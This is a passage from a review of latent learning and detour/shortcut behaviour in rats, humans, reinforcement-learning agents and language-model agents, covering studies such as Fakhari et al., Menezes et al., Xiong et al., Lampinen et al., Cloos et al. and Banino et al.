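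This agent uses a map to define the regions but does not search it for a route. Its run to the edge is a cached response because it reuses a stored value for going there. An animal may therefore store a lot of information about a place and still fail to use a shortcut across it.

### When several algorithms fit

Algorithms that look quite different can make the same choices. Suppose the goal in a graph model keeps adding one unit of activity, and the spread continues until it settles. If $g$ is a list with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the activity of all the places is

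$$p=g+\eta Vg+\eta^2V^2g+\cdots=(I-\eta V)^{-1}g$$

This has the same form as a successor table computed from single steps, with $\eta V$ in place of $\gamma T$. Every room in the ring has two exits, so on a random walk $T$ is half of $V$. If the walks continue through G, a graph model with $\eta = 0.45$ would therefore have the same preferences as a successor table with $\gamma = 0.9$. Watching the agent in an unchanged maze could not distinguish the two, but adding a barrier could distinguish the graph model from a successor table learned by temporal differences.

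Latent learning also has more than one explanation. In *A Computational Model for Latent Learning based on Hippocampal Replay*, Scleidorovich, Llofriu and colleagues reproduced the benefit of unrewarded exploration in a maze of several T-junctions by having the agent replay earlier paths.

A better way to tell such models apart is to fit them to ordinary trials and then see which one predicts what people do at a barrier. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer did this in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), using a grid of 4 by 7 squares. Players usually lost points on some squares, so the shortest path was not always the best. After six blocks of practice with varying starts and goals, the experimenters blocked the best path in about a third of the test trials. In the first experiment, 17 of 19 people reliably switched to the best remaining path. In the second, which had more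 paths and more uncertain losses, 27 of 36 did.

Fakhari and colleagues compared 12 models. In the third experiment, a mixture of the successor representation and a planner fitted the practice trials best, and the successor representation alone fitted them slightly better than the planner alone. But in the test blocks, the planner alone predicted people's choices best. It also performed best in the second experiment, though less clearly. In the first, simpler experiment, a successor model that searched only for the shortest path performed best.

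At the barrier in the first experiment, even after a person had found the way blocked, the successor representation wrongly assigned a probability of 0.63 to trying the same move again and only 0.08 to turning back. The planner assigned the blocked move a probability of 0.03. The mixture did badly because the practice trials had put almost all its weight on the successor representation.

These results may fit with those from the Tartarus maze. Fakhari and colleagues' participants already knew the other paths, and they knew from the instructions that an accident might block one route, so they had good reason to plan. In the Tartarus maze, people had to discover each new layout. People may plan when they know enough and otherwise rely more on what they have learned from recent paths. Fakhari and colleagues suggest a model that switches to planning after a surprise but did not test one.

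### Blocked paths in the prefrontal cortex

Recordings from the brain could help to separate models that predict the same behaviour. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose that this region at the front of the brain represents a whole planned path at once. In their model, one group of neurons stands for where the animal is now, another for where it will be after one move, another for after two moves, and so on. Each neuron's activity settles at a level given by

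$$r_{\delta i}\propto e^{\beta R_{\delta i}}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,r_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\,r_{\delta+1,k}\Big)$$

Here $r_{\delta i}$ is the activity of the neuron that represents being at place $i$ after $\delta$ moves, and $R_{\delta i}$ is the reward expected there at that time. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly reward affects activity. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the animal can move from place $j$ to place $i$, and 0 otherwise. The two sums make a neuron more active if its place can be reached from a likely earlier place and leads to a likely later one. Activity therefore settles on a connected path that collects reward.

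Jensen and colleagues trained artificial networks in mazes whose walls changed on every trial, with an input that listed the walls. The networks did nearly as well as ones trained in a single maze. They came to represent moves between places, and the input for a wall suppressed the neurons for moves through it. The network could then plan a detour without changing its connections, so a new barrier need not require relearning even if the connections store the layout.

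The networks received the position of every wall, whereas an animal has to notice a barrier and remember it. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this information could come from the senses or the hippocampus. de Cothi and colleagues cite recordings in which place cells hardly changed when doors closed in a four-room maze, and others in which replayed paths followed a changed layout. If these findings hold generally, replay may show what an animal knows about a barrier better than the ordinary firing of place cells does.

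Existing recordings cannot test the prefrontal theory, but it makes predictions that other models do not. Stimulating neurons that represent a place three moves ahead should make the animal more likely to be there after three moves. Once an animal has found a passage shut, the neurons that represent moving through it should stay inactive while the animal plans a detour, even before it sets off.

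## Can artificial agents use what they learned when nothing was rewarded?

Some artificial agents can, but this depends largely on where they store what they learned. Agents learn faster after exploring without reward if their networks predict which places they will visit. Other networks often learn a fact during one task but fail to use it in another unless the experimenter shows them the original experience again. Language model agents that write notes can use them for goals they receive later, although a false note can make an experienced agent do worse than a beginner.

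Researchers have been building agents that explore without an outside reward since the early 1990s. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, describe several kinds. Curiosity methods give the agent an internal reward, for example for reaching places where its predictions are wrong or improving quickly. Goal-exploration methods let the agent choose its own goals and practise reaching them. These agents still learn from a signal that their designers chose, so their exploration is unrewarded only in the sense that they get no reward for the later task while exploring. Such methods help an agent see more of its surroundings, but a latent learning test is needed to measure whether it can use what it saw.

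### Exploring with a successor representation

Menezes and colleagues tested whether an agent's later learning depends on how it explored, as it does in rats. Their agent uses a deep successor representation, which replaces the table of expected visits with a neural network.

They ran the agent in an open grid of 100 squares and in a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. It had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward at the goal. The unrewarded trials took one of three forms:

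- **Targeted:** each trial ended when the agent reached the place where the reward would later be.
- **Continuous:** each trial lasted a fixed number of steps, and the agent started from various places.
- **Mistargeted:** each trial ended when the agent reached a wrong place. Menezes and colleagues used this form only in the open grid.

A comparison agent had no pre-exposure and could earn the reward from its first trial. Over 30 simulations of each condition, the agents with targeted pre-exposure learned fastest once the reward appeared. Those with continuous or mistargeted pre-exposure needed more trials but still generally did better than the comparison agent. When the agents received images instead of a simple label for each square, the mistargeted group did worst in the first few rewarded trials, much like the rats that had learned the wrong platform.

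The differences came from what the network had learned to predict. After targeted pre-exposure, its predictions near the goal already resembled those of a fully trained agent. Menezes and colleagues computed the values each agent would have if given the reward's exact location. High values extended further from the goal after targeted pre-exposure than after continuous pre-exposure, so an agent far away had a clearer indication of which way to go.

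Part of the targeted group's advantage may come from how Menezes and colleagues simulated the time that rats spend confined in the goal box. They made the agent repeatedly replay a step from the goal to itself, but not in the continuous condition. In the open grid, agents failed to master the task when the researchers instead trained the goal's predictions towards zero. In Tolman's maze, agents without the extra replay learned more slowly and less steadily, although pre-exposure still gave them a head start.

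The comparison agent also had a disadvantage unrelated to the maze. It started with random predictions and random reward weights, so its first choices followed arbitrary preferences. The pre-exposed agents had already learned that reward was close to zero everywhere, so some of their advantage may come from having lost such preferences. Testing another group that had explored a different maze, like Sutherland and Linggard's naive rats, would show how much.

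The experiment measured how quickly the agents learned over many rewarded trials, so it shows savings, but not that an agent could go straight to a reward after being shown where it was. Russek and colleagues tested that in simulations with a simpler agent that stored its predictions in a table.

Better exploration made the successor agents' knowledge more useful. Agents that had explored Tolman's maze with one-way doors mastered the doorless version under the 500-step limit, while those that had explored it without doors did not. The doors had stopped the agents from turning back, so they had learned to predict forward movement through the maze.

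Menezes and colleagues ran the same tests on a Dyna agent. Its later learning did not depend on the form of pre-exposure, and exploring with doors did not help it in the doorless maze. They conclude that the sensitivity to exploration comes from the successor representation, which depends on how the agent usually moves. This conclusion fits the theory, but a Dyna agent's performance also depends on how much it replays, so the result may not hold for every Dyna agent.

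Trappe reports a stricter sign of latent learning in the oscillator-based phasor agents. After unrewarded exploration and replay, the agents could reach the goal as soon as the reward was introduced, so this success cannot come from learning about the reward through repeated trials. They also had an advantage on detours.

In the separate maze experiment that included scrambled replay, intact replay raised the success rate for starts in the practised part of the maze by 45.5 percentage points, from 43%. Trappe describes Dyna-Q as a "strong upper bound" in this test. The experiment tested whether agents could reach a goal from new starting places, so it does not show how the two kinds of agent would compare after unrewarded exploration.

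### Training a language model on its own answers

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found latent learning in language models. They used a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. With rewards $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ for the answers, the credit for answer $i$ is

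$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set the credit, $A_i$, to 1 for every answer, right or wrong. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

The experiments compared ordinary rewarded training with an unrewarded phase followed by rewarded training. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics scores below are averages over six problem sets. The screen scores measure how often a model found the right item on a screen, and the phone scores measure how often it chose the right next step in a longer task.

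| Model and task | Untrained | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, mathematics | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B, mathematics | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B, mathematics | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |
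| Qwen 3B, screens | 62.2 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 7B, screens | 78.4 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3B, phone tasks | 38.6 | 49.1 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 7B, phone tasks | 56.9 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 |

("Untrained" here means before this extra training. The models for the screen and phone tasks were versions of Qwen that can process images.)

The unrewarded phase raised every mathematics average. It also helped the smaller Qwen model on screen and phone tasks, but not the larger one. Xiong and colleagues compare this pattern to latent learning in Tolman's rats.

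The final advantage over rewarded training alone was small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points in mathematics. The largest gain, for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from five extra correct answers, three in a set of 30 contest problems and two in a set of 40. The mathematics table gives the best average each trained model reached, which favours trained models over an untrained one with a single score. Xiong and colleagues list 500 training steps for each kind of mathematics training, so models that went through both phases appear to have had twice as much training as those trained only with rewards.

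A rat in an empty maze learns where each passage leads. In the unrewarded phase, the language models had no new surroundings to learn about. In mathematics, they saw a problem and their own answers, without learning which answers were right. In the computer tasks, they proposed actions for screens from a fixed dataset, but the actions had no consequences they could observe. The models could still become more consistent or better at presenting their answers.

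The Llama scores suggest that some of the improvement came from how the models presented their answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B model scored 23.0% before training and 64.4% after the unrewarded phase. Before training, the 1B model scored 26.8% and the 3B model scored 45.6%. The largest model is unlikely to have known the least mathematics, so before training it may often have failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program recognised.

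A model can also score higher by becoming more consistent. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many wrong answers. Training that makes its most common answer more common will raise its score on this problem, but lower its score on problems where its most common answer is wrong.

Equal credit can produce such changes even though it does not favour correct answers. The model samples only four or five answers per question, and training makes whichever answers happen to come up more likely. The method also divides each answer's contribution by its length, $|o|$. In the first update after the model writes its answers, the average effect on its parameters $\theta$, leaving out the penalty, is

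$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right]$$

This is the same update the model would get from a reward of one divided by the length of its answer, so equal credit amounts to a small reward for brevity. A model that often ran past the limit of 3,072 tokens (pieces of text) could score better just by finishing sooner. Comparing the lengths of its answers before and after training would show whether this happened.

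Xiong and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the gains. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the original model's probability of writing token $y$ next, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ the probability under the model that wrote the latest answers. The theorem gives the best new probability under the training rule as

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\min\big((1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y),\;\tau\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

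Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far a probability can rise in one round, and $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. By the theorem, the new model does at least as well as the original.

The theorem's key assumption is that the ratio $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ never falls as the true usefulness of the token rises, meaning that wherever the model has changed, it has already shifted towards better tokens. The theorem shows that training preserves this improvement, but not where it comes from. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 for every token and the formula returns the original model unchanged. The proof also leaves out the division by length.

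These results are therefore better described as self-training than as latent learning. Experimenters could check for sharpening by giving each model a hundred attempts at every problem. If the unrewarded phase only made existing answers more consistent, the share of problems solved at least once should not rise. To test for latent learning, they could let a model explore an unfamiliar program without a task, then give it a goal and compare it with a model that had explored a different program.

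### Facts that a network stores but cannot use

Lampinen and colleagues gave their networks new information and tested whether the networks could use it for a purpose they had not practised. Their simplest test used codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with other symbols. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 4,096 codebooks. The training data included the full definition of each codebook and many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message.

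The network then had to encode a message using only those symbols, given the codebook's name but not its definition. It could reproduce the definition from the name, and it could encode the symbols correctly when given the definition. But it almost always failed when it had to recall the definition from its weights and apply it.

The second test measured whether a network could reverse simple facts it had learned. Lampinen and colleagues made up 1,000 things and related them in 20 ways, as in "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The network learned 20,000 facts in one direction and all but 200 of them in the other. It also saw many examples with both directions side by side, from which it could have learned the general rule. It remembered the 200 remaining facts in the direction it had seen, but almost never produced the reverse.

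Networks do better when a simpler association points to the answer. In another test, the network could often infer a missing fact about one kind of thing from facts about similar things, as someone who knows that most birds have wings might guess that eagles do. Performance fell when Lampinen and colleagues used wrong answer options that shared these associations.

The maze test with 15 practised objects and five held-out ones came in two versions. In one, an agent learned by trial and error from images in 3,072 mazes. In the other, an agent learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. The agents earned rewards for reaching the practised objects or imitated routes to them, so their training was unrewarded only for the held-out five. In both versions, the agents reached the practised objects from new starting points much more often than the held-out ones.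 They still reached some held-out objects, because an agent that wanders around will find some objects without remembering where they are.

The agents had not learned where the other objects were, even though their training required them to register what they saw. The trial-and-error agents had to reconstruct each image and instruction, and the imitating agents had to predict the next piece of each observation. But reconstructing an image is a different task from finding something later. Suppose an agent is told to go to a blue pyramid and passes a red sphere on the way. Reconstruction trains the network to represent the sphere while it is in view, and navigation training teaches it which way to turn for the pyramid. Neither teaches it which way to turn at the start when the instruction names the sphere.

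The same problem occurs with the codebooks even when the network has memorised their definitions. Training linked each codebook's name to its definition and separately taught the network to encode messages with a definition in its context. It never required the network to recall the unused entries from its weights while encoding a message, so it did not strengthen that ability.

A successor representation is less vulnerable to this problem because its learning rule applies to every later state, whatever the current goal. If an agent repeatedly passes the sphere on its way to the pyramid, it raises its estimate of how often it will visit the sphere's location from the places that come before it. If the sphere later becomes the goal, the agent only needs to attach a reward to that location.

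Some language models combine facts from separate training documents. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which models learned that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the models sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations could produce this result, and note that success rates in such experiments are usually low.

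### Putting the episode back in front of the agent

A network that cannot use a fact stored in its weights may be able to use it when it appears in context. Lampinen and colleagues supplied relevant records from training with each new problem, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. This largely solved the codebook and reversal tests. In the mazes, it clearly raised success on the held-out objects, but the agents still reached them much less often than the practised ones. Finding a route from memory takes many steps, rather than the single step needed to reverse a fact.

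The networks also needed practice in using records. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that showed both directions of a fact together, the network with retrieved records got only about 12% of the reversals right. After a similar change in the codebook test, its accuracy was about 6%. In the mazes, agents that had learned by trial and error failed to find the held-out objects if each training episode contained only one goal. With several goals per episode, agents could benefit from looking back, because something seen on the way to one goal could help with the next. These agents also needed many different mazes. When trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, they did not do well on the held-out objects even with retrieved episodes.

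The experimenters chose the relevant records for the agent, which is the hardest part of remembering. A real agent would have to find them among everything it had experienced. In the text mazes, Lampinen and colleagues also had to choose episodes that began at or near the agent's current position and in which the object had been visible. An agent could therefore have followed the old path until the object came into view. This uses unrewarded experience, but it is easier than joining parts of several journeys into a new route.

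Another solution is to prepare for other goals during training. An agent can go back over an episode and work out how it would have reached the objects it passed, or a language model can generate the reverse of each fact it reads. This makes later retrieval unnecessary, but it takes more computation in advance. It also requires someone to guess which goals or questions will come up, whereas retrieval can wait until the goal is known.

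Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to the work of the hippocampus, which helps animals remember particular events. The animal evidence for this comparison is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus prevented latent learning in some experiments, but a 1982 study found it in rats with such damage.

### Notes from a virtual island

Language model agents can store what they learn as text and read it later. Cloos and colleagues placed copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each copy received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no task.

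Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours on the island. Every hour, the island was reset and the agent's context was cleared, but the agent kept its files. One file recorded events and another held general knowledge. The model's weights never changed, so the agent could carry information from one hour to the next only in those files.

Some of the agents learned facts about the island that its designers did not know. One agent threw a block during a jump and saw it rise to about 32 units, above the 19.55 it had measured for a throw from the ground. It guessed that the block had picked up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should reach a lower height than one thrown from the ground, even though it started higher. The agent tried this and measured 16.27. The simulator's code does add part of the thrower's velocity to the block, but the designers had not realised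 that this made such high throws possible. Six of the 13 agents made the same discovery.

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four goals and compared their performance with that of 13 new agents, which had the same model and instructions but blank memory files. Each agent had one hour per goal on a fresh copy of the island.

| Goal | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
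| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire, the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents built only four blocks high | Similar overall, and every agent built higher than four blocks |

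Twelve blocks are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. Almost all the experienced agents had found this out while exploring. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p of about 0.02 for the difference between 8 and 2 successes out of 13.

Written memory allows a more direct test than weights do, because an experimenter can delete one piece of knowledge and leave the rest. Cloos and colleagues removed every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files. Over five runs, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly. They deleted the technique of throwing during a jump from another agent's files. That agent's typical time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It also put more objects there, perhaps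 because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

False notes help explain the poor towers. One of the weakest builders had recorded that placing blocks was unreliable for stacking and that throwing them worked better. When Cloos and colleagues deleted this note, the agent built significantly taller towers. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one, during its 30 hours or in the tests. The newcomers had no false notes and could find out what worked.

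Agents sometimes corrected their own notes. One had written that the rock could not be placed, then tried again from a greater height and succeeded. Another recorded that it could juggle two blocks. It later counted 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, with both blocks caught in each cycle, even though a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It realised that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, so it corrected its notes and repeated the attempt with proper waits. However, a false note can persist if the agent trusts it and never tests it.

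This is stronger evidence of latent learning than the self-training experiment, because the agents observed what their actions did and later used what they had observed to reach goals that someone else chose. But many agents had already done similar things for their own reasons. They had stacked blocks into towers, and eight had recorded how to reach the Spire. The comparison therefore shows that the agents could reuse skills they had taught themselves, but it gives less evidence that they could combine what they knew in ways they had never practised.

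The one-hour tests also gave every agent time to learn. One newcomer discovered the rock technique during the tower test and used it to build five towers. Its final score therefore depended on how well it explored as well as on what it knew at the start. Its first choice of method would have reflected only what it already knew. For the tallest tower, an hour may have been long enough for newcomers to learn everything they needed.

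Testing a group that had spent 30 hours on a different island would help separate knowledge of this island from general practice with the commands. The deletions partly separate the two, but Cloos and colleagues chose only three agents for them and ran each version five times per goal. Those repeats show the effects were reliable for these three sets of notes, but not how often exploration produces notes that help or harm.

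The benefit also depends on an agent exploring widely without being given a task. Five agents that weren't given the description of a curious character took up about as wide a range of activities as the original 13. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did much less, even though they had that description. Only one of these ten recorded reaching the Spire, so most would have had no notes on how to get there.

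## Do deep reinforcement learning agents find detours and shortcuts on their own?

Some deep reinforcement learning agents do, but the clearest successes come from agents trained in mazes whose doors kept opening and closing. Agents trained in an unchanging maze usually need many thousands of further steps to adapt to a barrier, and some never try a new shortcut. These agents choose their actions with a neural network and have to learn most of what they need from experience, whereas Edvardsen and colleagues built the map and the route-finding rules into their grid-cell model.

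### Remembering a layout without relearning it

At each step, a recurrent network combines its recurrent state $h$ with what the agent senses, $o_t$, and picks an action from the result:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

After training, the weights $\theta$ stay the same, but $h$ keeps changing with what the agent senses. The layout of a new maze can therefore be stored in $h$, while $\theta$ contains only general rules for recording and using layouts.

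In the seven-room ring (S–A–B–G–E–D–C–S), suppose that one number in $h$ is 0 until the agent bumps into a barrier between B and G, and 1 afterwards. The weights can make the agent turn towards C at S whenever that number is 1, so one bump is enough for a detour. Without such a number, the agent has to relearn its route by repeatedly running into the barrier, missing its reward and adjusting its weights slightly, until its choice at S changes.

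The network must first learn to record barriers. Recording them doesn't help if it trains in one unchanging ring, but it does if a different passage is shut each time. However, training with changing barriers could also teach the network simply to switch routes whenever it hits one. Such training can therefore help an agent pass a detour test, but it also makes passing weaker evidence that the agent has a map.

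### Doors that open during the test

The best-known early success came from DeepMind. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a recurrent network to track its position from its own speed and turns. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer came to fire like grid cells. The researchers had not designed this pattern, but they had trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, so it learned from correct information about its position and heading.

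A second recurrent network controlled the agent's movements. It received the view ahead, the last reward and action, and the position network's current activity. It also received the position network's activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal. The second network could compute the direction and distance of the goal by comparing the two patterns of activity.

Banino and colleagues compared this grid agent with two others. The place agent received the true activity of simulated place cells, which identifies a location but is less useful for working out the direction to a distant location. The image agent received no position signal and relied on its view, rewards and previous actions.

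All three agents trained in mazes with several rooms and a new layout in every episode. Each time an agent reached the goal, the agent restarted from a random place and the doors opened or closed at random. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agents in a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze. Five parallel corridors led towards the goal, and only the one at the far end was open until the agent had reached the goal once. All five were then open for the rest of the episode.

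Banino and colleagues gave 10 points for each arrival at the goal and averaged the agents' scores over 100 episodes. The human was a professional game player who had 10 practice episodes in each kind of maze and 20 test episodes.

| Maze | Grid agent | Place agent | Image agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms, layout fixed within an episode | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms, doors changing after each arrival | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
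| Larger mazes with changing doors, longer episodes | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | Not tested |
| Straightened sunburst maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | Not tested |

In the sunburst maze, the grid agent reached the goal about twice as often as the other two agents and strongly preferred the most direct corridors. All three agents had practised with changing doors, so this practice cannot explain the grid agent's advantage. However, it does mean that the grid agent was already used to newly opened doors. The test therefore shows that the agent could apply a practised skill in a new maze, but does not show that it would discover shortcuts after training in a maze that never changed.

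The doors were at the near ends of the corridors, so an agent that knew the direction of the goal could head that way and look for an open door without knowing how the corridors connected. The scores also include every trip in an episode, so they are weaker evidence about the agent's first choice after the doors opened.

In a second maze, the shortcut ran through a corridor the agents had never seen inside. The start room had three corridors on each side, and the goal was at the bottom left or bottom right. During training, the corridors nearest the goal were always shut at both ends. One of the other two on each side was open, and the open one could change each time the agent reached the goal. The grid and place agents did about equally well during training. When all the doors opened in the test, the grid agent took the new corridor, while the others kept to the longer routes they had learned.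 The agents had trained in this maze and had seen its doors change, but their training had never rewarded them for using the shortest corridor.

To test whether the grid-like units mattered, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the stored goal pattern. The agent scored 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units, 152.5 when they chose units at random, and 151.7 when they chose units that fired in patches but not in a grid. The difference is fairly small, perhaps because the agent had learned during training to navigate with some of its goal units switched off. The researchers tested only the best-performing agent, in an open arena without doors. The experiment therefore links the grid-like units to finding a remembered goal, but it does not show that they produced the shortcuts.

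Changing the stored goal had a clearer effect. After an agent had reached the goal six times, the researchers replaced its stored goal pattern with one from a random place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although the weights and the arena were unchanged.

### Agents that find the goal but do not remember the way

Dhiman and colleagues questioned whether agents like these use what they learn about an unfamiliar maze at all. They tested a simplified version of the agent from *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016). The simplified agent had a recurrent network and received camera images of the maze, but no signal about its position. During training, it also had to predict how far away things were and whether it had returned to an earlier location.

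Dhiman and colleagues made their experiments harder in steps, first fixing the start, the goal and the maze, then varying the start, the goal and finally the maze. When the maze stayed the same throughout training and testing but the goal moved between episodes, the agent generally returned to the goal faster than it had first found it. It therefore used some knowledge of the maze, though it often did not take the shortest path.

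This advantage disappeared in new mazes, even for agents trained on 1,000 others. It was also missing in ten of their training mazes, so unfamiliarity was not the only problem. On two very simple maps with two routes to the goal, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% and 42.6% of the time, no better than chance.

Dhiman and colleagues tested whether agents could use a maze's layout to return to a goal. An agent that cannot do this is unlikely to use the layout to plan a detour. The agents had practised on many mazes, none of which changed during an episode, and the tests did not block a path or open a new one either.

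The results fit with those of Banino and colleagues, whose image-based agent also did poorly in the sunburst maze. In both studies, a camera and a recurrent network were not enough for flexible navigation. But each study tested only a few designs, and a network may store the layout without using it well.

### What an agent without sight remembers

Wijmans and colleagues looked for such stored information more directly. Their agents, which could sense only their own movements, trained in 483 simulated houses for about two billion steps. The agents reached 95.1% of their goals in 18 new houses.

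These agents could not see obstacles and had no touch sensor, but if an agent tries to go forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A simple classifier could detect from the agent's recurrent state, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision. This means the agent registered barriers, which it would have to do before it could plan a detour.

The agents also used information from many steps earlier. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent state from only the most recent observations and varied how many they included. Performance kept improving until they included about 1,000 steps. An agent travelled 89 metres on average in that many steps, so short-term memory of the last wall could not explain the improvement.

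In the memory experiment described earlier, second agents that repeated a trip with the first agent's memory of it scored 85.0 out of 100 for path efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the first agents. A sighted agent with a camera and depth sensor scored 84. Second agents with an empty memory scored about 72, partly because the comparison left out trips that the first agent failed to complete. The inherited memory therefore accounts for about 13 of the 22 points gained.

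Much of this gain came from skipping wasted movement. Wijmans and colleagues marked the loops by hand in 216 of the first agents' paths and found at least one in 62% of the paths. Loops averaged 101 steps, and the second agents usually skipped them. Another network, trained to recover an agent's past positions from its memory, was less accurate for positions on loops, so the first agent had apparently begun to forget them. The second agent could therefore take a shorter path by following the parts of the first agent's path that remained in memory, without planning a new route.

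But the second agents also crossed ground that the first agents had not visited. On trips where the first agent's path had been less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from that path. On return trips, the average distance was 0.55 metres. A forward step is 0.25 metres, so most of these shortcuts were probably cut corners, such as crossing a room diagonally instead of following its walls. They required some knowledge of where there was free space, but not necessarily of another route through the house.

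Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. They measured its accuracy as the area shared by the drawn and true plans, divided by the area covered by either:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\text{drawn}\cap\text{true}|}{|\text{drawn}\cup\text{true}|}$$

The average was 32.5% with a trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. For example, if an agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The untrained memory controls for this because the network drawing from it had learned about the same houses, so the 20-percentage-point difference must come from what the trained agent had stored.

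The results were mixed for agents with a depth camera. The overlap was 40.1% with a trained agent's memory and 42.9% with an untrained agent's, but on a measure that weighted free and blocked areas equally, the trained agent's memory scored higher, at 61.8% against 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see has less need to store a detailed plan, and might remember only how places connect and get the rest from its camera. They could not run the memory experiment on sighted agents because those agents' first trips were already nearly as short as possible.

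The blind agents had practised in many houses, but the houses did not change. The second agents had also learned from reward to use inherited memories, although that reward had not shaped what the first agents stored. The results are good evidence that ordinary training on navigation can produce a usable record of a new place. They do not show whether an agent would correct that record after finding a familiar doorway shut.

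### How often the shortcut was open in training

If practice matters, agents should use a shortcut more readily when they have encountered it more often. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a small maze where a long wall separated the start area from a corridor leading to the goal. The agent could always go round the end of the wall. In some episodes it could also take the shortcut, a gap in the middle of the wall that was otherwise filled by a pink section. The gap was open with a probability $p$, fixed throughout each agent's training.

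Liu and Borisyuk copied each agent at 36 points in training, froze the copies and ran each one through 50 episodes with the gap open and 50 with it shut. All the agents soon learned the long route, but their use of the shortcut depended much more on experience. By the end of training, agents with $p=0.1$ took the open shortcut about half the time, while those with $p$ of 0.3 or more took it nearly every time.

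Even with $p=0.1$, an agent trained for at least 30,000 episodes after it had started to reach the goal regularly, since training continued for six million steps and no episode lasted more than 200. The gap was open in about 3,000 of those episodes. Agents needed thousands of chances to learn a shortcut that they could see. With more training, the remaining agents might also have learned to use it every time.

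This is not a strict shortcut test, because every agent had already encountered the open gap in the same maze. The pink section also made it obvious whether the gap was open. An agent could learn to go straight ahead when it saw no pink and around the wall when it did, and both could be cached responses. Liu and Borisyuk measured how practice builds a shortcut habit, and their study is a reason for caution when agents are tested in mazes that resemble their training mazes.

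Liu and Borisyuk also examined how the networks responded to the pink wall, by comparing each unit's activity across the maze when the gap was open and when it was shut. Early in training, this difference became smaller, especially in agents that rarely saw the pink wall. Later, those agents developed the largest differences as they learned to use the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to choose a route strengthens the network's coding of that cue more than seeing it often does. But an agent that takes the shortcut also faces and moves in different directions when the gap is open, which could explain some of the increase even if its units did not respond to the wall itself.

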